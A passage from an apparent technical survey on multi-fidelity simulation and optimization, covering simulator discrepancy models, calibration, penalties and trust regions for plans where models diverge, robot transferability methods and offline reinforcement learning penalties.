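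The scale factor ρ changes which gaps look suspicious, because a plan then stands out only if its discrepancy δ is unusual. Suppose the cheap simulator ignores a source of drag and inflates every distance by 25%. Plans that score 10, 8 and 4 in the cheap simulator then score 8, 6.4 and 3.2 in the expensive one. With ρ = 0.8, δ is zero for all three plans, and the cheap simulator ranks them correctly. Without the scale factor, the gaps are 2, 1.6 and 0.8, and the winner might seem to exploit model error because its gap is the largest.

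The code-to-reality model takes more work because θ is unknown. As Tuo and Wu describe the procedure, the engineer starts with prior distributions for θ, the noise variance and the settings of the Gaussian process for δ_r. A sampling program then draws many combinations of these quantities from the posterior distribution, along with the values of δ_r at the plans tested in reality. To predict the outcome of a new plan, the engineer runs the code with each draw's θ and adds the correction interpolated from that draw's δ_r values. The spread of these predictions measures the uncertainty.

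This requires thousands of code runs. If the code is slow, Kennedy and O'Hagan fit another Gaussian process, called an *emulator*, to a limited set of runs at different values of x and θ, and use it in place of the code.

### What the models assume

The code-to-code model assumes that δ is independent of c, so once the engineer knows c(x), c's scores for other plans add no information about h(x). The code-to-reality model makes a similar assumption. The documentation of mogp-emulator, a software package for fitting emulators, treats the discrepancy as independent of both the code and its best input values.

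Independence may not be a reasonable assumption when a search has picked the plan for its high cheap score, but if every plan has some error of its own, a fitted ρ corrects much of the problem. Suppose c(x) = h(x) + e(x), where h and e vary independently across plans, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of h from c is then c/2, so the fit gives ρ = 0.5, and a plan with a cheap score of 5 has a predicted expensive score of 2.5. Smith and Winkler's argument calls for this downward correction, and an engineer who fixes ρ at 1 omits it.

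Rare, large errors are harder to detect from a random sample. Suppose the two simulators agree exactly on 99% of plans, and their scores there have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the other 1%, a joint breaks in the cheap simulator and adds 6 to the score, regardless of the plan's merit. Twenty expensive runs on randomly chosen plans have an 82% chance of including no broken joint. If they include none, the fit gives ρ = 1 and a discrepancy of zero with almost no variance. Yet among the plans that score above 5 in the cheap simulator, only about one in 30,000 does so without a broken joint. A random sample will therefore probably miss the dependence between δ and c that dominates among the plans the search returns, so the sample should include some of those plans.

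Most applications also assume that δ is smooth, with the same length scale everywhere. This assumption fails when a joint breaks. The simulators must form a ranking, with the expensive one as the target of the prediction. If the expensive simulator is the faulty one, a good fit will accurately predict its faulty scores.

### One expensive run and three plans

A small example shows how a discrepancy term affects the choice of plan. Let each plan be a single number x, fix ρ at 1, and give δ a prior mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. The engineer makes one expensive run, at x = 0, where the cheap score is 5 and the expensive score is 3, so δ(0) = −2. With a single observation, the formulas that Ji and colleagues give reduce to

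$$m(x) = -2e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad v(x) = 1 - e^{-x^2}.$$

Two other plans, at x = 0.5 and x = 3, also have cheap scores of 5.

| Plan | Predicted δ | Corrected mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 (run in both) | −2.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| x = 0.5 | −1.76 | 3.24 | 0.47 | 2.29 |
| x = 3 | −0.02 | 4.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

An engineer who picks the highest corrected mean will choose the plan at x = 3, whose cheap score is almost uncorrected because nobody has run the expensive simulator near it. Subtracting two standard deviations is meant to guard against this, but the plan at x = 3 still beats the one at x = 0.5, and reversing their order would take more than 3.29 standard deviations. The plan at x = 0 beats the one at x = 3 by only 0.02 after the subtraction, so if the cheap score at x = 3 were 5.03, that plan would still win.

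The calculation is correct given the prior, under which an unvisited plan is as likely to be underrated as overrated and a gap above 2 has about a 2% probability. But the gap in the only expensive run was exactly 2. An engineer who took this as a sign that the prior was too narrow might raise its variance to 4, the value that makes the observation most probable. The corrected means would stay the same and the standard deviations would double, so the bounds would fall to 1.35 at x = 0.5 and 0.98 at x = 3, reversing their order.

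A pessimistic prior mean has a similar effect. With a prior mean of −1 for δ and the variance still at 1, the bounds are 2.18 at x = 0.5 and 1.99 at x = 3. So whether the cautious bound favours the plan near a known fault or the one far from any test depends on settings that one run can hardly determine.

This matters more when a search uses the corrected score as its new objective. Each expensive run that reveals a gap lowers the corrected score within two or three length scales of that plan. The search then moves to the nearest high cheap score outside the lowered area. If a single fault inflates the scores of a wide range of plans, the search may find the same fault repeatedly. Suppose the range is ten length scales wide in each direction and a controller has ten parameters. Covering that range with a grid of four values per parameter would take over a million points. Estimating the mean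 of δ from the data instead of fixing it at zero would help a great deal, since after a few runs with similar gaps the engineer would expect the same gap at unvisited plans.

Kersting and Kohler describe a correction based on ordinary regression and real experiments that can behave the same way. They fit a fast approximation to the simulator, then fit a second function to the differences between the approximation's predictions and the experimental results, and add the two functions. When there are few experiments, they add artificial data points at other inputs, with the difference set to zero. This keeps the correction from varying wildly, but it also returns the corrected model to the simulator's prediction wherever nobody has done an experiment.

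A plan with a high corrected mean may still be a good candidate for the next run of the expensive simulator, even if the prediction is uncertain. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization has rules for choosing such runs. The engineer should do that run before building anything.

### Unknown parameters

Calibration parameters cause another difficulty, and O'Hagan has studied it with a deliberately simple machine. The machine turns effort x into work. The simulator predicts βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction, and the true value of β is 0.65. Friction lowers the real output to

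$$r(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) first fits β with no discrepancy term. The estimates depend on the range of efforts at which the machine was measured, as the table shows (standard deviations in parentheses).

| Range of x | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 (0) |
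| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 (0) |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations between 0.1 and 4, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations above the estimate, and more data make the engineer more confident in the wrong value.

A second example in the same slides shows what this can do to a plan. An object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools, and its real temperature at time t is 10t(1 + t²/10)^−1.5. The simulator assumes exponential cooling. O'Hagan fits it, again with no discrepancy term, to 91 measurements taken between t = 0.1 and t = 1. The fitted simulator predicts a peak of 19.42 at t = 5.00, but the real peak is 12.17 at t = 2.24. Someone who waited until t = 5 to catch the peak would find a temperature of only 7.64, by the formula above.

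With measurements from 0.4 to 4, a range that includes the real peak, the fitted simulator predicts the peak at t = 2.52, when the real temperature is about 12.05. This time is now nearly optimal, even though the object's initial heating rate is estimated as 12.77 instead of 10.

Adding a discrepancy term makes the uncertainty about the parameters more realistic, but it also makes the parameters hard to learn. For every value of θ, the discrepancy δ_r(x) = r(x) − η(x, θ) makes the model match reality perfectly. Statisticians call such a model *non-identifiable*, since even unlimited data can't separate the effects of θ and δ_r without prior knowledge. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) applied a Gaussian process discrepancy to the simple machine. According to O'Hagan's slides, the posterior for the efficiency became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the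 true value.

The standard reply is that prediction suffers less than calibration. For noise-free measurements at plans x₁, …, xₙ and a given θ, the predicted mean at a new plan is

$$\eta(x,\theta) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\,[\,r(x_i) - \eta(x_i,\theta)\,]_{i=1}^{n}.$$

The correction cancels the code's error exactly at any measured plan, whatever θ is. Between closely spaced measurements, predictions can vary only slightly with θ. Tuo and Wu show that the prediction converges to the true response as the experiments fill the region, although the method can give unreasonable estimates of θ. Their analysis covers a common family of kernels and codes that take little compute to run.

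The machine example fits this. With measurements between 0 and 4, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's model predicted the output at x = 1.5 well, and more data improved the prediction. At x = 6 the prediction was still acceptable, but more data didn't improve it, and predictions get worse at larger x. O'Hagan notes that far from the data, the prediction reverts to that of the calibrated simulator, as it did for the plan at x = 3 in the one-run example.

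A single measurement shows why. At x = 2 the machine's real output is 1.18. An efficiency of 0.65 with δ_r = −0.12 fits this exactly, and so does an efficiency of 0.50 with δ_r = 0.18. With a length scale of 1, the correction has shrunk to almost nothing by x = 6, where the true efficiency of 0.65 predicts 3.9 and the wrong one predicts 3.0. The real output is 3.0, so the wrong efficiency matches it by luck. The true efficiency fails because friction reduces output more at high effort, and the correction for friction at x = 2 didn't extend to x = 6.

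The code-to-code model has a milder form of this problem, because a few runs can't separate ρ from δ. At x = 0, the cheap score is 5 and the expensive score is 3. A model with ρ = 1 and a local discrepancy of −2 fits these scores as well as one with ρ = 0.6 and no discrepancy. At x = 3, the first model predicts an expensive score of 4.98 and the second predicts 3.00. Unlike θ in the code-to-reality model, ρ becomes easier to estimate as the engineer adds shared runs at widely separated plans with different cheap scores.

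Other methods make θ itself easier to estimate. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, restricts the prior for the discrepancy to functions that are orthogonal to the code's gradient with respect to θ. Roughly, this prevents the discrepancy from reproducing the effect of a small change in the parameters. Kersting and Kohler mention Tuo and Wu's L2 calibration, which chooses the θ that brings the code closest to reality across the region. Neither method is enough to protect a planner on its own, since a code that is close to reality on average may still be far from it at the winning plan.

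Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the machine's true efficiency only after they put realistic knowledge about the discrepancy into the prior. They required the discrepancy to be zero, with zero slope, at zero effort and to become more negative as effort grew, because friction can only reduce the work the machine delivers. An engineer who knows that a joint solver tends to create energy in fast motion could build a similar constraint into a prior for the simulator's error. O'Hagan warns that predicting beyond the data requires even better prior knowledge than estimating the parameters does.

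### Levels that cannot be ranked

Some sets of simulators can't be ranked by overall accuracy. One robot simulator may model ground contact well but treat the limbs as rigid, while another models flexible limbs but models contact crudely. Ji and colleagues met this problem in simulations of the hot matter that forms when heavy nuclei collide. Each simulation has three stages, and physicists can choose between more and less accurate models for each, so one combination may be better than another in the first stage and worse in the last.

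Ji and colleagues draw the simulators as a graph, with an arrow from each simulator to any direct refinement of it. If two cheap simulators, with scores c₁(x) and c₂(x), are different simplifications of the same expensive one, the model becomes

$$h(x) = \rho_1 c_1(x) + \rho_2 c_2(x) + \delta(x).$$

In a test with a 20-dimensional function and five simulators, a Gaussian process fitted only to 25 expensive runs predicted poorly. A ranked model that also used 125 runs from two of the cheaper simulators did slightly better. The graph model did much better, but it also used another 125 runs from the remaining two simulators, which there was no natural way to include in the ranked model.

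A second fast simulator helps find exploits if it lacks the first one's fault. But the graph still needs one simulator at the top as the target, so errors in that simulator remain undetected. The prior also treats simulators at the bottom of the graph as independent, although two models of the same robot usually agree on much and may share some errors.

### Rival models in Earth system science

More flexible models don't always predict better. Xiong, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes*, compared the code-to-code model with three alternatives on a three-level tsunami simulator and on JULES, a two-level land surface simulator. They left out expensive runs one at a time and predicted each from the rest.

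One alternative, a deep Gaussian process, relates the expensive score to the cheap one by a curve instead of a constant ρ. It had the lowest error on JULES, and all 30 held-out results fell within its 95% intervals. If the intervals were exactly right and the results independent, this would happen about 21% of the time. But on the tsunami simulator it did worse than a model that ignored the cheaper levels, apparently because 10 expensive runs were too few to learn the shape of the curve.

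The BayHEm method had the lowest error on the tsunami simulator. Its strictest form saves parameters by using the posterior distribution for the cheap level, both mean and covariance, as the prior for the expensive level. But where the cheap simulator has already scored a plan, the posterior has almost no variance, so the prior for h(x) allows almost no gap. A search scores every candidate in the cheap simulator, so to detect exploits an engineer would need one of the looser versions that Xiong and colleagues describe, which fit a new covariance at the expensive level.

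Leave-one-out tests like these measure accuracy on runs chosen to cover the range of inputs. Fitted discrepancy models can do much worse on the inputs that a search picks as best, which these tests don't include.

### From a corrected score to a corrected plan

When the cheap simulator's best plan has a large gap, the engineer has to decide whether to change the plan. Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2024), in *Hyper-Differential Sensitivity Analysis with Respect to Model Discrepancy*, estimate how far the best plan would move if the search had included the discrepancy. Their method is meant for expensive simulators that can be run only a few times, perhaps fewer than five, and can't be called from inside the search.

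The idea is easiest to see with one variable and ρ = 1. Let x₀ be the plan with the highest cheap score, so that c′(x₀) = 0. At the peak of the corrected score c(x) + δ(x), the slopes of the two functions must cancel. If the discrepancy is small and close to a straight line near x₀, the peak moves by about

$$-\frac{\delta'(x_0)}{c''(x_0)}.$$

Suppose c(x) = 10 − (x − 2)², and the expensive runs suggest that δ(x) = −3 − 0.6(x − 2). The cheap simulator's best plan is x₀ = 2. The slope of δ is −0.6 and the curvature of c is −2, so adding δ moves the best plan by −0.3, to x = 1.7. The corrected score there is 7.09, compared with 7.00 at x₀. The engineer should expect 3 points less at x₀ than the cheap simulator predicted, and changing the plan recovers only 0.09 of them.

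The formula doesn't include the size of the gap at x₀. If the peak were ten times flatter, with c(x) = 10 − 0.1(x − 2)², the same discrepancy would move the best plan by −3 and gain 0.9 points. One run at x₀ gives only the size of the gap, so to estimate the slope of δ, the engineer needs runs of the expensive simulator at several plans around x₀, or strong prior assumptions.

Hart and van Bloemen Waanders work with the full simulated state, such as the velocity at every point of a fluid, instead of a single score. This helps catch exploits that a score would miss. A robot might cover 10 metres by walking in one simulator and by sliding in the other, and the scores would match even though the motions are quite different. But if the plan and the state each take 10,000 numbers to describe, a linear discrepancy has more than 100 million parameters. The method relies on the structure of the equations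 to avoid handling these parameters one by one.

A few expensive runs can't determine that many parameters, so the method draws random discrepancies that are consistent with the runs and calculates how each one shifts the best plan, which gives a distribution of best plans. The engineer can tell fairly clearly how to improve the plan if the shifts agree, but not if they point in many directions.

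Hart and van Bloemen Waanders acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to reach the expensive simulator's best plan. It also requires smooth scores and a discrepancy small enough that it only shifts the original peak. If a controller scores well by breaking a joint, the correction might just make it jerk the limb a little less hard. A good walking gait may be in a different part of the search space, so the engineer would have to search again to find it.

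## Penalties on plans where the models diverge

An engineer who sees a large gap between the two models can penalize the plan or rule it out instead of correcting its score or moving it. As the earlier example with a good and a bad region showed, this helps only if a large gap is a sign that the expensive model is probably wrong too.

### Subtractions, limits and Pareto searches

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the gap from the expensive score, so that the search maximizes

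$$h(x) - k\,|g(x)|,$$

where the engineer chooses k. A hard limit keeps h(x) as the score but rejects every plan whose gap is larger than some threshold. A Pareto search treats a high score and a small gap as separate objectives. It returns the *Pareto front*, which contains every plan that no other plan matches on both objectives and beats on at least one, and the engineer chooses from that list.

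Here is how these rules treat the four controllers from the earlier example.

| Controller | Expensive score h | Gap g | Penalized, k = 0.5 | Penalized, k = 1 | Gap within a limit of 2 | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | No | No |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 | −3 | No | No |
| C | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 9 | −4 | 7 | 5 | No | Yes |

Controller A won in the cheap simulator, but C and D both beat it on h, so no penalty is needed to reject it. The penalty matters only for the choice between C and D. D wins if k is below 2/3, and C wins if k is above 2/3.

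A constant offset can make any of these rules fail. If the cheap simulator added another 4 metres to every score, its ranking of the controllers would stay the same, but D's gap would become zero and D's score would look the most reliable. The engineer should therefore penalize the difference between a plan's gap and the gap a fitted discrepancy model predicts for ordinary plans.

The penalty's effect also depends on which score it is subtracted from. Before the expensive run, the engineer has only c(x) and a predicted gap, so the natural penalized score is c − k|g|. For a positive gap this equals h − (k − 1)g, and for a negative gap it equals h − (k + 1)|g|. With k = 1, a plan that the cheap model overrates gets its expensive score, while a plan that it underrates falls below its expensive score by twice the gap. D would score 1.

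### A lower bound on the true value

The subtraction has a simple guarantee. Suppose that for every plan the search considers,

$$|h(x) - r(x)| \le k\,|g(x)| + e,$$

where e is a constant allowance for error that the gap doesn't reveal. Then

$$r(x) \ge h(x) - |h(x) - r(x)| \ge h(x) - k\,|g(x)| - e.$$

The last expression, L(x), is a lower bound on the plan's true value. With k = 0.5 and e = 1, the lower bound is 6 metres for controller D and 5.5 metres for controller C.

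The same premise limits how much the penalty can cost. Let x̂ be the plan with the highest lower bound and x* the plan with the highest true value. Since h(x*) is at least r(x*) − k|g(x*)| − e,

$$r(\hat x) \ge L(\hat x) \ge L(x^*) \ge r(x^*) - 2\,\big(k\,|g(x^*)| + e\big).$$

The loss depends on the gap between the two models at the best plan, not on the gaps at plans that exploit model error, however large those are. If the models nearly agree about some excellent plan, the search will find a plan almost as good, but the guarantee is weak if they disagree about every excellent plan.

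The proof takes one line, so the result depends on the premise. In the example where both simulators have the faulty joint solver, c and h are both 10 and r is 5, so the premise holds only if e is at least 5. Because e is the same for every plan, subtracting it never changes which plan scores highest. It can only affect a release rule such as "build nothing with a lower bound under 4 metres". The penalty still steers the search towards plans on which both models make the same error.

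Grid refinement is the only case so far where theory gives k. For a second-order method with the cell size halved, k is 1/3, and multiplying by Roache's safety factor of 3 raises it to 1. But e still has to cover whatever the equations leave out.

For two unrelated simulators, k and e must come from real trials. Suppose an engineer tests 20 randomly chosen plans in reality and the premise holds for all of them. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the premise fails for less than about 14% of such plans. In a search over a million plans, that allows up to about 140,000 exceptions. Of these, the search is most likely to choose one where h is too high, because its lower bound is also too high.

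### The transferability approach

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed a version of the Pareto search for robots, called the transferability approach. Its expensive level is the physical robot, so the search can reveal errors that any number of simulators might share. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains the approach with a four-legged robot that has eight motors. Every motor follows a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 set the motion of all eight. The score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

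They first evolved controllers in simulation alone and then tested the best ones on the robot. Over ten runs, these controllers covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm in reality. The real distances varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

Because the controllers had only two parameters, the researchers could also map the whole space of them, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. Controllers in one region scored high in simulation but did very badly on the robot. But many controllers covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, and their real and simulated motions looked alike. The approach assumes that this is common, and that a simulator that is wrong about many plans is still accurate for some good ones.

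Most robots cannot be tested thousands of times, so the search has to predict which controllers will transfer. It does this in four steps.

1. When the robot runs a controller, the program computes a *disparity*. It takes the distance between the robot's simulated and real positions at each moment, squares it and adds up the squares.
2. It describes each controller by three features of its simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and the final heading.
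3. It predicts the disparity of an untested controller as a weighted average of the measured disparities, with more weight on controllers whose simulated behaviour was similar. This technique is called inverse distance weighting.
4. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for controllers with a high simulated score and a low predicted disparity.

The Pareto search ran for 200 generations with a population of 40. Every 20 generations, the robot tested the controller that differed most from the rest of the population, for a total of about ten real trials. At the end, the program picked the controller with the highest simulated score among those whose predicted transferability was above a hard threshold set by the user.

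Testing during the search, not only before it, puts trials near the plans the search is likely to return. A random sample taken beforehand can easily miss a rare fault, such as the joint in the earlier example that breaks in 1% of plans.

The behaviour features help for a similar reason. Many different settings of a controller can make a simulated robot bounce unrealistically high. A discrepancy term defined on the settings might need trials across that whole range, but these controllers all produce a similar average height, so a term defined on height can count one failed trial against all of them. Comparing whole paths also detects when a robot covers the right distance by the wrong route.

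Inverse distance weighting gives no measure of its own uncertainty. For a controller unlike any the robot has tried, it predicts roughly the average of the measured disparities. This is more cautious than the Gaussian process with a mean of zero, which predicts almost no disparity far from the data. But the prediction cannot exceed the largest disparity measured so far, so the method underestimates a new and worse kind of failure until the robot encounters one.

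Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis put the difference between simulated and real scores at less than 10% for high-scoring gaits found this way, compared with the figure of over 100% given earlier for the best gait from simulation alone. The gaits also covered more real distance than those from the other methods that Mouret, Koos and Doncieux tried, which included optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials and improving the simulation's winner with ten steps of local search on the robot. The approach sacrificed some performance, since it found neither the best possible gait in simulation nor the best in reality, each of which covered about 1,500 mm. The task was easy, with two parameters and many good solutions, but a second experiment in which a robot had to navigate a T-shaped maze gave similar results.

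### Why learn the limits of a simulator instead of correcting it

The transferability approach uses real trials to learn where the simulator is wrong, whereas Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy terms are fitted to them to estimate the size of the error. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis consider it easier to learn where the simulator is wrong, for two reasons. Some effects, such as air resistance in a simulator without aerodynamics, are hard to add from perhaps 20 trials. Many behaviours that fail to transfer are also easy to recognize, such as a robot exploding or jumping implausibly high.

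Mouret and colleagues make the same argument about predicting the real score directly. To do this from a controller's settings, a program would effectively have to learn the mechanics of jointed bodies from a few trials. Predicting that a gait won't transfer, however, may only require checking whether the legs move above some frequency.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test all of it. The rival statistical models estimated the real score from robot trials, and they did better than simulation alone but no better than optimizing directly on the robot. No method in the comparison kept the simulator and learned a correction to it, as a discrepancy term would. Such a term could use the same behaviour features as inputs. An engineer could also use it to find that a gait will cover 300 mm less than the simulator predicts and still be the best one available, whereas a disparity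 only indicates that the simulation is unreliable for that gait.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like future simulators to output a confidence estimate with each score. One way is to run each plan many times with slightly different settings, such as floor friction, and measure how much the score varies. This needs no real trials and would expose a gait that depends on one exact value of friction, but not a faulty joint solver that produces the same error at every level of friction.

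### Trust regions

A penalty on the gap between the models lets the search consider any plan, but lowers a plan's score where the models disagree. A *trust region* instead keeps the search close to a plan that the expensive model has already scored, and lets it move further only while evaluations with the expensive model confirm the gains. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, by Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, adapted the idea from classical optimization, where the cheap model is a quadratic approximation, to cheap models of any kind.

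Let x be the current plan and Δ the radius of the region. Each round has four steps, given here for a search that maximizes the score.

1. Correct the cheap model so that its score and its slope both match the expensive model's at x. Call the corrected score a.
2. Find the step s, no longer than Δ, that gives the highest corrected score a(x + s).
3. Run the expensive model at x + s, and move there if it scores higher than x.
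4. Compare the real gain with the predicted one and update Δ.

The comparison in the last step uses the acceptance ratio

$$R = \frac{h(x+s) - h(x)}{a(x+s) - h(x)}.$$

The update rule has two thresholds, typically 0.10 and 0.75. If R is below the lower one, the new radius is a fraction of the length of the step just taken. If R is above the upper one, the radius grows by a fixed factor, up to a maximum. If R is between them, the new radius is the length of the step, so the radius doesn't change if the step reached the edge.

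Suppose the current controller scores 6 in the expensive simulator, the radius is 1, and the corrected cheap model predicts a score of 8 for a step of length 1. Suppose also that the rule halves or doubles the radius.

| Expensive score at the new plan | Ratio R | Move there? | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.50 | Yes | 2 |
| 7.8 | 0.90 | Yes | 2 |
| 7.0 | 0.50 | Yes | 1 |
| 6.1 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.5 |
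| 5.0 | −0.50 | No | 0.5 |

The ratio is closely related to the gap. If the engineer corrects only the level of the cheap model and not its slope, the formula becomes

$$R = 1 - \frac{g(x+s) - g(x)}{c(x+s) - c(x)}.$$

A constant offset between the two simulators' scores cancels, so only the change in the gap between them matters. R is negative when that gap grows by more than the cheap simulator's score does, which is the condition found earlier for the expensive simulator to reverse the order of two plans.

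The method is provably reliable because the corrected model also matches the expensive model's slope at x. This makes it a good guide to the expensive model close enough to x, so if the region keeps shrinking, the search must eventually find a step that works, unless the expensive score is already flat at x. Alexandrov and colleagues outline a proof that the search approaches a point where the score is flat from any start, provided that the expensive score is smooth and bounded and the curvature of the cheap models stays limited.

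This guarantee applies to h, not r, and covers only a local optimum. It also requires the slope of the expensive model, which a physics engine with hard contacts may not supply. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe a version that avoids slopes by interpolating the error between plans scored with both models.

A poor cheap model can make a trust-region search slower than using the expensive model alone. Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues (2025) say in *BISTRO* that this happens mostly near the end of the search, because the two models rarely have their optimum in the same place. Their method uses the shape of the cheap model to get close to a good plan, then abandons the trust region and uses cheap runs only to reduce the noise in its estimates of the expensive model's slope. They report computational savings of up to 29 times in tests that included a shuttle re-entry problem with 20 variables.

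With several cheap models, the search can also track how reliable each one is. *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (Ha and Mueller, 2025) gives each cheap model a score that rises when a gain it predicted also appears in the expensive model and falls when it doesn't. If every score is below a threshold, the search relies mainly on the expensive model. It still builds the cheap models at the same plans, which takes little extra computation, so the search can rely again on a model that was misleading in one region when it reaches another. This suits simulators that are wrong only about certain kinds of motion.

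A model that takes less computation than the full simulation can do the check. *Multi-fidelity Learning of Reduced Order Models for Parabolic PDE Constrained Optimization* (2025) uses a simplified model, derived from the full equations, both to train a faster machine-learned model and to certify the faster model's proposals. If a proposal fails, the algorithm solves the problem again in a smaller region. According to the paper, the algorithm may never finish, because it can keep rejecting every proposal.

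*MF-SCBO* (2026) considers two ways to update the region. One waits for a full batch of expensive runs, while the other uses plans from every level and relies on a statistical model to predict their scores in the expensive simulator. The second updates the region more often, but it replaces the check against the expensive simulator with a prediction. If the statistical model's data include no cases of a joint breaking in the cheap simulator, the search may enlarge the region around a controller that breaks one.

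### Penalties in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded data, with no new trials. Model-based versions fit neural networks to the data and train the policy in the resulting simulator, where the policy can exploit the networks' errors in situations that the data don't cover. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for dealing with this. *MOPO*, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. *MOReL*, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, comes close to setting a hard limit on where the policy can go.

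MOPO replaces the reward for taking action b in state s by

$$\text{reward}(s, b) - \lambda\,u(s, b),$$

where u estimates the error in the predicted next state. Its theorem has the same form as the lower bound above. If u is never smaller than the real error and λ is large enough, the policy's total penalized reward in the simulator is a lower bound on its total reward in reality. A wrong prediction at one step can reduce the value of everything that follows by at most λu, and the proof adds up these losses.

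The λ the theorem requires can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts for 1% less than the one before, and u is the total variation distance, the largest error in the predicted probability of any outcome. Then λ is 99, and an error of one percentage point brings a penalty of 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. In practice users tune λ, which gives up the guarantee. The practical version of u has no guarantee either. MOPO trains several networks, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and uses the largest predicted standard deviation as u.

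MOReL measures disagreement as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions of the next state. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where the networks agree.

These penalties differ from a penalty on g in several ways. They apply at every step of a plan, so they can locate the moment at which a prediction becomes unreliable, whereas two final scores may agree by accident. They also need no expensive runs. On the other hand, the networks have equal standing and learn from the same records, so their agreement may show only that they extrapolate in the same way. An expensive simulator with a different solver is at least a separate source of information. (How well the spread between networks predicts their error is a question for tests.)

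MOPO also limits its simulated runs to a few steps from a recorded state, which works like a trust region around the data. A short horizon may also explain why the predictions in *Dream-MPC* are accurate. But penalizing disagreement about the next state wouldn't remove an upward bias in the value estimate, like the one in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, because the penalty doesn't measure that bias.

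### What a penalty costs

The choice of k determines how much performance the engineer gives up. At k = 0, the search maximizes h alone. When k is very large, the search favors plans that both models can predict perfectly, such as a robot that stands still. That robot scores 0 with no gap between the models, so it beats all four controllers in the table once k is above 7. A Pareto search doesn't require fixing k in advance, but the engineer still has to pick one plan from the front, and picking C over D involves the same judgement as choosing k.

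Real trials are the best basis for that judgement. They should include some plans with large gaps, because trials of plans with small gaps can't show whether the expensive simulator is accurate when the two simulators disagree. If it is accurate then too, the gap reflects a fault in the cheap simulator alone, and k should be close to zero.

The plans that a penalty rejects are often unusual. Fast, unstable gaits are harder to simulate than slow, stable ones, so the models' predictions tend to diverge whether or not the gaits work. Mouret and colleagues expect the best real gaits to be finely tuned as well, so a search for transferable gaits will tend to find simpler ones instead. This may be worthwhile for a robot that must work the first time. If the engineer can accept breaking a few robots, it is better to test the unusual plans than to discard them.

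Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe one way to do that with a six-legged robot. Their group first used a simulation of the intact robot to generate thousands of different gaits. They then damaged the real robot, so that the simulation was badly wrong, and let a second algorithm choose which gaits to try on it. For each kind of damage they tested, the algorithm needed about a dozen trials to find a gait that worked well. A penalty based on trials with the intact robot might have eliminated some of those gaits beforehand.

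The engineer also has to decide whether to penalize negative gaps, where the expensive model shows more improvement than the cheap one predicted. Trust-region methods don't penalize them and instead enlarge the region, as in the first row of the table of radii. Alexandrov and colleagues explain that optimization depends on predicting improvement rather than on general accuracy, but that accuracy matters more when a plan must also satisfy constraints. Their rule is consistent with treating the expensive model as the truth, because a negative gap then means only that the plan is better than predicted.

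If the expensive model can be wrong, the answer depends on which score the search maximizes. In a search on c, positive gaps are suspicious. A search on h favours plans that the expensive model overrates, so their gaps will tend to be negative. Controller D, which scores 9 in the expensive simulator and 5 in the cheap one, may have an excellent gait that the cheap simulator scores too low, or it may exploit a fault in the expensive simulator.

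A lower bound that ignores negative gaps needs the premise

$$h(x) - r(x) \le k\,\max(g(x), 0) + e.$$

For D, this assumes that the expensive simulator overestimates the distance by at most e, even though the cheap simulator's score is 4 metres lower. That is reasonable if the engineer knows why the cheap simulator underrates D, for example, that it ignores the spring in the robot's legs. Without such an explanation, the two-sided penalty is safer, and a real trial of D would be more informative than either penalty.

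## Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization and the treatment of gaps as uncertainty

To set a penalty, an engineer has to measure the gap between the simulators or guess it. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization instead treats an unmeasured gap as uncertain, and runs the high-fidelity simulator where the result seems worth the computation. Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for searches in which each score takes a lot of computation. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the score of every plan from the runs so far, and an acquisition function uses those predictions to determine which plan to run next. In the multi-fidelity version, the acquisition function also determines which simulator to use.

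### The loop

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, describe a loop that most of these methods share.

1. The engineer scores some starting plans at each level. In their own tests, a problem with six parameters starts with 30 expensive runs and 24 cheap ones.
2. A joint Gaussian process takes the level as one more input alongside the plan, so it gives a mean and a variance for any plan at any level. Its kernel can follow Kennedy and O'Hagan's code-to-code model, or it can multiply a kernel for plans by a kernel for levels.
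3. The program computes the acquisition function for every pair of a plan and a level, and picks the pair with the highest value.
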